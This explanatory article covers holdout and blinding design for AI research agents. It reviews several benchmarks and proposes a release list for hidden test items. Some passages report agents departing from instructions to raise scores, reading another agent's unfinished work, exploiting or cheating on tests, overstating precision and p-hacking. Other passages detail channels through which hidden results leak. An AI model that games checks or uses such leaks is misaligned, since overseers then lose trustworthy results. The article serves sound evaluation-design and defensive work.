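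Each sealed world has its own true values. In the task of measuring the Higgs boson's mass, for example, the mass and the signal strength vary, and some worlds may contain no Higgs bosons. Novák and colleagues also use twelve altered versions of the simulated detector, which change how accurately it measures particles and how often it detects them. A program tuned to the quirks of the public world will therefore give wrong answers in the others.

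Here the agent learns the outcome in the public world, but it cannot infer the outcome in any other world from that. It also cannot revise its program after the freeze, because it has stopped running by the time the program runs on the sealed data. The evaluators tested the isolation with ten hostile programs, some of which tried to read the true values or open a network connection.

A program could still take a shortcut if a file's size revealed the signal. Novák and colleagues prevent this by drawing the number of background events at random for each world. That number fluctuates by more than the signal adds, so the signal shifts the total count by less than one standard deviation. In the Higgs-mass task the shift is probably far smaller, because ordinary lepton pairs make up most of the events.

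### How the scoring treats uncertainties

The score compares the agent's program with a reference analysis by experts on the same sealed worlds. If the program reports a value $x$ with uncertainty $\sigma$, the true value is $t$, and the experts' uncertainty is $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$, the penalty for that world is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(z^2 - 1\right), \qquad z = \frac{x-t}{\sigma}$$

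The logarithm rewards small stated uncertainties, and the other term penalizes values that lie further from the truth than their uncertainties allow. Apart from some smaller deductions, the score relative to the experts is $e^{-2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is averaged over the worlds.

An agent scores best by stating its actual uncertainty. Suppose the experts measure the Higgs mass to 0.2 GeV, and the agent's values are typically wrong by 0.2 GeV as well. If the agent states an uncertainty of 0.2 GeV, it scores 100 percent. If it states 0.1 GeV, the logarithm adds 0.69, but $z^2$ now averages 4, which subtracts 1.5, and the score drops to 20 percent. If it states 0.4 GeV, the score is 53 percent.

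A further term detects a bias too small to notice in any one world. If a program is always wrong in the same direction by half its uncertainty, its combined result over the 40 sealed worlds of the Higgs-mass task is off by 0.5 times the square root of 40, or 3.2 standard deviations.

Novák and colleagues tested eleven models on two Higgs measurements and two detector calibrations, with 99 sessions on each of the four tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60 percent of the experts' score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 38 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 31 percent. If its uncertainties are accurate, an analysis that scores 60 percent is as precise as the experts' would be with 60 percent of the data. Scores varied widely between sessions with the same model. On the Higgs-mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49 percent, but its best session scored 89 percent. On every task, the five leading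 models' average score was no higher with an expert's step-by-step plan than with only background information.

When the agents misjudged their uncertainties, they underestimated them far more often than they overestimated them. Many claimed precision equal to or better than the experts', but their values were not correspondingly close to the truth. JFC's Higgs analysis could not have revealed this pattern, because a single result of 1.20 ± 1.13 agrees with the expected value whether the real uncertainty is 1 or 2. The pattern is clear across dozens of worlds with known answers.

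Understating uncertainties also makes an early look at the result more dangerous. If an agent states half its real uncertainty, an ordinary difference of one standard deviation looks like two, so more results will seem to need correcting.

Six sessions did beat the experts, all with Gemini 4 Argon on the calibration of jet energies. Their corrections to the energy scale were about as accurate as the experts', but their stated uncertainties were about half as large. That counts as a success in these sealed worlds but might not on real data, because the experts' wider uncertainties also allow for differences between simulation and reality. The sealed worlds barely contain such differences, since Novák and colleagues built them from largely the same kind of simulation they gave the agents. The benchmark therefore probably understates how often agents would be overconfident in a real experiment.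 It also can't test for a background that the simulation leaves out.

### Visible and hidden tests in machine learning

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, a collection of tasks for research agents made from 1,000 machine-learning papers. For each paper, one set of agents reproduces the published method, and a new agent then tries to beat it. The new agent may test its ideas any number of times on a visible set, while a held-out set stays hidden to detect shortcuts and overfitting. An average task has 16 visible measures of success and 16 hidden ones.

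The rules also limit how an agent may win. In one task, it must improve an image classifier without changing the size of the model or the training data. Lu and colleagues report that the strongest agents beat the reproduced method 74 percent of the time.

The leaderboards average the visible and hidden results, so an agent that gains 20 points on the visible measures and nothing on the hidden ones would get credit for 10. The hidden results alone would measure real progress better, and the gap between visible and hidden results could be reported separately as a measure of overfitting.

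Hiding half of the tests doesn't hide the outcome either, because the agent can check at any time whether the new method beats the old one on the visible half. If the halves are random samples of equal size, the visible result correlates at 0.71 with the result from both halves combined. This is acceptable in a contest, because the agent's job is to find a better method, but it would be a serious weakness in an experiment meant to establish fairly whether a particular method works.

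The image task uses part of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. When data are public, hiding files in the workspace works only if the agent also cannot download the hidden pictures and their labels from somewhere else.

### A holdout that did not exist yet

A closed file is most secure when it isn't on the computer. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) asked agents to find a better way of combining 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Each agent could edit one script, and a program it was not allowed to change scored the script on 65 forecast dates from 2000 to 2016. The program gave the script only the data available at each date, so the script could not use later data to make its forecasts.

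Shin ran three separate searches, with 661 experiments in all. Only after they had ended did he add the data for 2017 to 2025 and score the chosen scripts on them once. The table gives each script's typical forecast error divided by the error of the simple average, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Search | 2000–2016, visible to the agent | 2017–2025, added later | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
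| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 2 had apparently halved the forecast error, but on the new data the improvement was only 19 percent. Run 3 had shown a 19 percent improvement, but on the new data it did worse than the simple average. This looks like the adaptive overfitting one would expect when an agent receives more than 200 exact scores on only 65 dates. Bertran and colleagues saw much less overfitting, but their test sets were far larger.

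Some of the loss came from the pandemic, which made 2020 very hard to forecast. Even the simple average's error roughly doubled on the new data. With 2020 excluded, Run 1 kept its whole improvement. The evidence that Runs 1 and 2 are really better than the simple average is also weak, because 36 quarters is a small sample. If they were no better, leads of this size would still appear by chance 18 and 13 percent of the time, respectively. Shin therefore treats these figures as descriptive.

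The agents in these searches also departed from written instructions in pursuit of a better score. The rules told them to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but all three moved away from this as progress slowed, partly because the rules also encouraged "more radical approaches" when progress stalled. Run 2 went furthest and built a new method that ranked the forecasters and corrected their biases. By contrast, the restrictions that Shin had built into the software did not depend on how an agent interpreted the instructions. The closures in JFC and HEP-Ex-Bench also differ in whether they rely on written instructions or on restrictions built into the software.

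Shin found the drift because the system had logged every experiment, including the failed ones. The final scores alone would not have shown when the agents drifted from the intended method or in which direction.

### Answers the agent already remembers

Shin notes that a model's memory can contain information about a holdout even when the holdout is absent from the workspace. A language model trained on recent text may have learned about the euro area's growth from 2017 onwards, including the collapse in 2020. It might then inadvertently favour a rule that copes well with such a shock. File permissions cannot prevent this leak, because the information is in the model itself.

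JFC's Higgs analysis had the same problem more severely. The prompt named the CMS publications that contain the official result, and any capable model could state that the Standard Model predicts a signal strength of 1. CMS had also used these collisions, along with others, in its published measurement. The remembered 1.01 therefore came partly from the same data, and closing the signal region could hide only how the agents' own analysis compared with it.

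Agents do not always steer toward a published value. ALEPH's physicists had measured the width of the Z boson as 2.495 GeV. Using archived ALEPH data, JFC's agents reported 2.451 ± 0.012 GeV, which is 3.4 standard deviations lower when both uncertainties are included. They traced the gap to an imperfect correction for how many events passed their cuts at some beam energies, and did not change the result. This is one case, and the agents may have been unable to fix the correction, but it suggests that remembering the answer can bias agents without always doing so.

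HEP-Ex-Bench changes the correct answer so that agents can't rely on remembered values. The real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV, but in a sealed world it may be 115 GeV, or any other value from 100 to 200 GeV. Novák and colleagues also change the particle's production rate and decays to match, so each world is physically consistent. A test submission that reported a remembered value scored less than 1 percent of the experts' score.

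This works only with many worlds. In a single world with a mass of 125 GeV, a program that always answers 125 from memory beats the experts, because their measurement fluctuates around the true value. Novák and colleagues simulated seven kinds of faulty analysis. With one randomly chosen world, some of them beat the experts up to 35 percent of the time. With ten worlds this fell to about 3 percent, and with twenty to less than 0.5 percent.

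Researchers can change the true Higgs mass only in simulation. For real data, adding a secret constant to the result, as KTeV's physicists did, offers some protection. If the harness runs the fit and shifts every value it shows by that constant, an agent that remembers the Higgs mass as 125 GeV still cannot tell whether its own result is above or below that. This fails if the agent can run the fit itself on unshifted data.

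Measuring something new avoids the problem, since there is no published answer to remember. One of JFC's ALEPH analyses measured how particles split off inside jets, in a form that nobody had published for electron–positron collisions. The agents could still have steered their result toward the predictions of several simulation programs, but it came out 9 to 18 percent above all the modern ones. The first draft claimed that the data ruled these programs out with high significance. A reviewing agent found that the draft had treated the systematic uncertainties too simply, and the final version dropped the claim. Moreno and colleagues present the measurement only as a candidate result, because there is no earlier one to check it against.

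Recent material also helps. Lu and colleagues plan to keep adding new papers to Scientist World so that it tests research rather than recall. This works for a paper that appeared after the model's training ended, as long as the agent can't find it online, but only until developers train the next model. Data that do not yet exist are safer. Shin could repeat the economic test with growth figures from after the models' training, but he would have to wait many years, since even 36 quarters were too few to distinguish the better methods from the simple average.

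## Writing the release list for a research agent

An invented experiment shows how to draw up a release list. A research agent must test whether a new way of training a language model beats an established one, the baseline. The agent writes the training code, tunes both methods and writes the analysis. The harness trains and keeps the models and holds 2,000 hidden test items, each scored right or wrong. The outcome is the new method's accuracy on those items minus the baseline's. The baseline gets about 70 percent right, and a gain of 3 points would be worth having.

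Chance alone scatters each score by the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000, or 1.02 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two models, N (new) and B (baseline), that answer the same items:

$$\text{SE}_{N-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_N^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_N\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results, which is usually positive because both tend to fail the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the difference varies about as much as a single score does, which corresponds to an $r$ of 0.5. With that correlation, the difference in the invented experiment also has a standard error of 1.02 points, and the agent would detect a real 3-point gain about 83 percent of the time.

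### Matching the physics terms to the experiment

The signal region corresponds roughly to the new method's answers to the hidden items. The outcome is a difference between two methods, so the baseline's answers to the same items belong in the closed region too.

The nearest thing to a sideband is a development set on which the agent tunes its settings, say 1,000 further items from the same source, but this is the loosest match of all. A particle appears at its own mass, so physicists can examine the masses on either side without seeing the signal. A better method is better on most kinds of item from the same source, so the development set contains the whole effect. The difference between the methods' scores on that set has a standard error of 1.45 points, so if one method is really 3 points better, it will score higher there 98 percent of the time.

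Scientist World compares each agent's gain on the visible tests with its gain on the hidden ones. The rank correlation was 0.57 for agents improving a published method and 0.69 for agents inventing their own. A gain on the visible tests came with a loss on the hidden ones in only 8 percent of runs in the first group and 5 percent in the second.

Tasks that the new method should not affect can serve as a control region. If the method is meant to improve arithmetic, the agent could use translation. Physicists use a control region to measure a background, but the agent's translation scores don't enter the result. They are only used to check whether the harness treats the two models alike, which is closer to how physicists use a validation region. A gap of 4 points on 1,000 translation items would be 2.8 standard errors, assuming similar accuracy and correlation. The scores alone would not show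 whether the cause was a faulty harness or a side effect of the method.

For simulation, the harness can plant an effect in real answers. It trains the baseline twice, runs both models on the development items, and corrects enough of one model's wrong answers to give it a 3-point lead. MicroBooNE's physicists did something similar when they laid simulated neutrinos over real recordings. The agent's analysis should recover the planted lead and report no lead when the harness plants none. This tests the analysis code, but it cannot show how the new method changes a model's mistakes, because no theory predicts those changes the way physics predicts a particle's decay.

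The open subsample is a random tenth of the hidden items, 200 in all, which the harness releases and then leaves out of the result. Leaving them out lowers the chance of detecting a 3-point gain from 83 to 79 percent, a small loss that the other figures in the example ignore. It also removes any bias from tuning on those items, but comparing the two methods' scores on them would still identify the better method 82 percent of the time. The harness should therefore release the questions and reference answers, plus a fixed number of rejected responses from each method, say 20, so that the number does not depend on either score.

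Test items also come in groups more often than collisions do, for example as several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. The harness should open each group as a whole, because one question about a passage reveals something about the others.

### The list, item by item

| Item | Status before commitment | What the agent receives |
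|---|---|---|
| Training data | Open | All of it, without copies of test items |
| Development scores | Open after alteration | Whether a method's latest version beats that method's own best |
| Test-set size and grouping | Open | The numbers fixed when the set was built |
| Class balance | Open | The share of each correct answer, also fixed at the start |
| Run times in training | Open | The times, except for an agent that must not know the arms |
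| Run times on hidden items | Closed | Nothing |
| Crash messages | Open after alteration | The same error, reproduced on an open item |
| Logs from open data | Open | The full log |
| Logs from hidden items | Closed | "Finished" or "failed" |
| Arm labels | Open after alteration | "A" and "B" |
| The baseline's hidden score | Closed | Nothing |

**Training data** are safe to release because they existed before either model did. The harness has to remove copies of test items itself and withhold the list of what it removed, since that list would be a partial copy of the test. The agent could still set aside some training data and score the models on them, so hiding development scores works only while the harness withholds the trained models from the agent.

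Development scores in the altered form do not show which method is ahead. Altering the scores will not hide this in some experiments, because the agent has to handle the models directly and will then know the likely direction of the result. In those cases, the best course is to fix the measure of success, the rules for excluding items and the number of tuning attempts per method before the first development score, and to report that the analysis was not blind to direction.

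**Test-set size and class balance** do not depend on the outcome, and the agent needs them to plan the analysis. The number of items that the harness managed to score does depend on the outcome. If it could read 1,990 of one method's answers and 1,850 of the other's, those counts suggest that the first method did better. Class balance can also reveal part of the result when combined with other releases. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 1,000 of the 2,000 items, and a log shows that a model answered yes 1,400 times. At least 400 of those answers are wrong, so the model cannot have scored above 80 percent.

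**Run times** on hidden items can reveal a model's accuracy. Suppose a model may retry until its answer passes a check, so that a solved item takes one minute and a failed one takes five. At 70 percent accuracy, a test of 2,000 items takes 4,400 minutes. If the agent learns that the test took 4,160 minutes, it can work out that the model solved 60 more items, which raises the accuracy to 73 percent.

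**Crash messages** are the most likely leak, because the agent has a good reason to ask for them. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compares how well different kinds of error message help an agent recover from a mistake. In an early version of the experiment, some of the messages and task prompts contained the answers. This leak made two kinds of message roughly tie, which would have reversed the paper's main conclusion. The paper's remedy is a script that searches everything the model can see for known answers and close paraphrases. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, a failure report may repeat the input and the model's prediction but never the correct answer. This reveals too much for hidden items, because the agent could start tuning on the inputs.

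**Logs** from hidden items should stay closed because the agent's own code writes them and could print anything. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* (Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) describes competitions whose organisers ran the entrants' programs on hidden patient data. In two of them, the organisers strictly limited the size of the logs. A size limit works well for protecting terabytes of breast scans, but it would not protect a test score, since the right-or-wrong results for all 2,000 items fit into 250 bytes. The paper also advises returning error logs only from simulated or open data, which suits this case better.

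**Arm labels** matter because an agent that knows which method is new may expect it to win. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different prior beliefs and found that they explored different analyses. It did not test whether hiding labels helps, so that benefit is an inference. The agent that wrote the new training code will probably recognise its own method even without labels, so a second agent should write the analysis from files marked A and B. If the second agent sees the scores, it could still favour choices that make the difference look significant, whichever method that difference favours.

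### Why the baseline's hidden score stays closed

The baseline's hidden score gives information about the outcome even though it doesn't involve the new method, because the outcome is the new method's score minus the baseline's. If the baseline happens to do badly on these particular 2,000 items, the new method will tend to come out ahead.

Suppose the chance errors in the two scores, $N$ and $B$, have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$. Then

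$$\text{Cov}(B,\,N-B) = r\sigma^2 - \sigma^2 = -(1-r)\sigma^2, \qquad \text{Var}(N-B) = 2(1-r)\sigma^2$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the baseline's score and the measured difference:

$$\rho = \frac{-(1-r)\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

In *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, Clifton and Clifton (2019) derive the general formula for medical trials, where the baseline is a patient's score before treatment. They call the correlation a statistical artefact because it appears whether or not the treatment works.

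An open fraction $f$ of the data has a correlation of $\sqrt{f}$ with the full result, so the baseline's score can be compared with an open subsample:

| Correlation $r$ between the methods | Correlation of baseline score with the difference | Open fraction with a correlation of the same size | Expected shift in the difference if the baseline is 2 points unlucky |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.71 | 50% | +2.0 points |
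| 0.5 | −0.50 | 25% | +1.0 point |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | 10% | +0.4 points |

With Wang's typical value of 0.5, releasing the baseline's score reveals as much about the luck in the final result as opening a quarter of the test set would. It reveals less than that about the effect itself, because the baseline's score is the same whether or not the new method works.

To use this leak, the agent must know what the baseline should score. Suppose the baseline scores 70 percent on the 1,000 development items and 68 percent on the hidden ones. The development score is uncertain by 1.45 points, so only about a third of the gap is likely to be bad luck on the hidden items, and the expected shift falls from 1 point to about 0.3. For a well-known baseline that many groups have measured, the shift would stay close to 1 point. An agent that wanted the new method to win could then commit at once after seeing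 68 percent, or argue for a different version of the baseline after seeing 72.

The correlation changes if the variances differ, and *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the formula for that case. If the new method's true score were 80 percent, its score would vary less than the baseline's, and the correlation would be −0.60 instead of −0.50. Averaging several answers to each item weakens the leak. Wang finds that chance in two models' answers usually contributes more to the difference between them than the choice of items does. Averaging reduces that chance variation and so raises $r$, which also makes the experiment more precise.

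Keeping the score closed adds almost no work, because the harness can run both methods on the hidden items in the same job after the freeze. Lu and colleagues do much the same in their setup, where agents that start from the published method see its visible score as a target, but the harness removes its hidden scores from the workspace.

### The order of operations

1. **Close the files.** The harness keeps the hidden items out of the agent's workspace. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) blocks test files by their path and records refused reads, but it does not cover agents that break out through the operating system, so removing the files is safer. Each run also needs its own fresh copy of the code. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. This step rests on evidence. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures how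 often coding agents exploit tests, found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero.

2. **Release what is on the list.** Anything not listed stays closed, and whoever runs the harness calculates the combined leak before adding an item. This rests on the statistics and on analogy with physics. No experiment has yet shown that such a list makes agents' conclusions more accurate.

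3. **Log every release and every refused request.** The closest working precedent is OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records. As the Bennett Institute (2025) describes it, researchers write their code on dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and a public page lists every job. At least two people check any result before it leaves the secure environment. The precedent is only an analogy, because the platform protects patients' privacy. Its users can see their results and submit a revised analysis.

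4. **Freeze the code and the rules.** The frozen package includes the training code, the random seeds, the statistical test, and the rules for crashes and retries. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, would add the history of pilot runs, since a setting that survived fifteen trials may owe its place to luck. Software can enforce the freeze. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts the experiment refuses to run unless the plan matches the committed version exactly. The agent's analysis script should also have passed its planted-effect tests by now. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes that order of work for experiments that AI agents helped to run.

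5. **Run once, outside the agent's reach.** The harness copies the frozen code, tests both methods on the copy and then deletes it, so that no hidden material remains where an agent could find it.

6. **Report every run.** That includes crashes and abandoned attempts. One part of the experiment in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, the plan's log fixed the rule that another failure would count as missing data, and the paper reports it that way.

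The evidence for freezing is indirect but fairly strong. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents repeat a well-known economic study of employment, and their reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Most of the bunching came from trying different specifications, including different measures of employment. The agents did not choose on significance alone and seem also to have considered what was sensible, which makes the bias harder to spot in any single analysis. Vaccaro found that the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 reasonable versions of one experiment on language models, which leaves a lot of room for this kind of bias.

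The freeze can require a person's approval. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a system for social science that hides the final estimates until the researcher has approved the study's design. The restriction applies to the researcher as well as the agent, which is sensible because a person who has seen the result can pass it on to the agent by asking for one more check.

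The evidence for the throwaway copy in step 5 is mixed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared how well models extend code written by agents and code written by people. Tests for earlier, finished tasks stayed in the workspace in only one version of the experiment. Visible tests raised success by 4 to 5 points on both kinds of code but left the gap between them almost unchanged. A leak that helps both sides equally may therefore do little harm to a comparison, but there is no guarantee that it will help both equally, and making a copy takes little effort.

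### When the agent needs a closed item

If the frozen code crashes on a hidden item, the harness should first try to reproduce the crash on an open or invented item with the same feature, such as an unusually long question. If that works, the agent can fix the fault without seeing anything hidden.

If it does not, somebody outside the analysis should look. OpenSAFELY's *Security* page describes how a small number of staff may open patient-level data to find faults, while researchers see only log files and summary results. For a research agent, the outsider could be a person or a second agent that takes no further part in the analysis and returns only a corrected line of code.

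Lu and colleagues let the original agent make the repair. If the hidden test fails to run, the agent gets five turns in which it can install missing packages but cannot change its method. If those fail, it gets three more turns, flagged in the record, in which it can edit the method. The agent cannot read the hidden data at any point. This seems a reasonable compromise for a mismatch in file formats, though a flagged edit to the method should also appear in the published result.

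Opening the item and discarding it is the last resort. Losing one item in 2,000 hardly matters, but a general rule of discarding items that crash would bias the result. Suppose both methods get 1,400 of the 2,000 items right, and 40 of the new method's failures are crashes. If the harness drops those 40 items for both methods, the new method's score rises to 1,400 out of 1,960, or 71.4 percent. The baseline loses about 28 correct answers and stays at 70.0 percent. The new method then appears 1.4 points better than an equally accurate baseline.

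It is safer to count a crash as a wrong answer and to set that rule in advance. In Novák and colleagues' sealed worlds, a program that fails similarly gets the score of an analysis that learned nothing from the data. If the fault is in the test, such as a wrong reference answer, the harness can correct it and rerun the frozen code. Ellrott and colleagues count this among the main advantages of collecting programs instead of predictions. Both methods have to run again, and the report should give the results from before and after the correction.

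### What closing too much costs

Hiding files from an agent can make it worse at its job. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks, where passing was legitimate. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance, but some agents could still write code that recognised particular tests. Read-only access is therefore better suited to a development set than to the hidden items.

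A fault that nobody can see is a greater danger. Suppose the new method really scores 73 percent, but it writes 4 percent of its correct answers as "42.0" where the answer key has "42", and the checker rejects them. Its score falls to 70.1 percent and the gain disappears. An agent that sees only "finished" would report that the method does not work. The 20 rejected answers from the open tenth would probably reveal the problem, because about two of them would be correct answers in the wrong format.

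An agent may still miss a fault in data it is allowed to examine. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 agents the same database of porous materials and asked which material could store the most methane. Fifteen chose the same entry. Its file lacked some of the material's charged particles, which left empty space that the real material does not have. At least ten agents recorded warning signs and explained them away. Eight of the agents had to pass enforced checks, and all eight could reproduce their main number, compared with one of the other eight. But the checks did not improve the conclusion, because the number the agents reproduced came from the same faulty file.

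Kim found the fault by auditing the database before the agents started. Whoever runs the harness can likewise check the reference answers and the answer checker for the 2,000 hidden items before either model exists. There is no result to protect then, so the auditor can look at everything.
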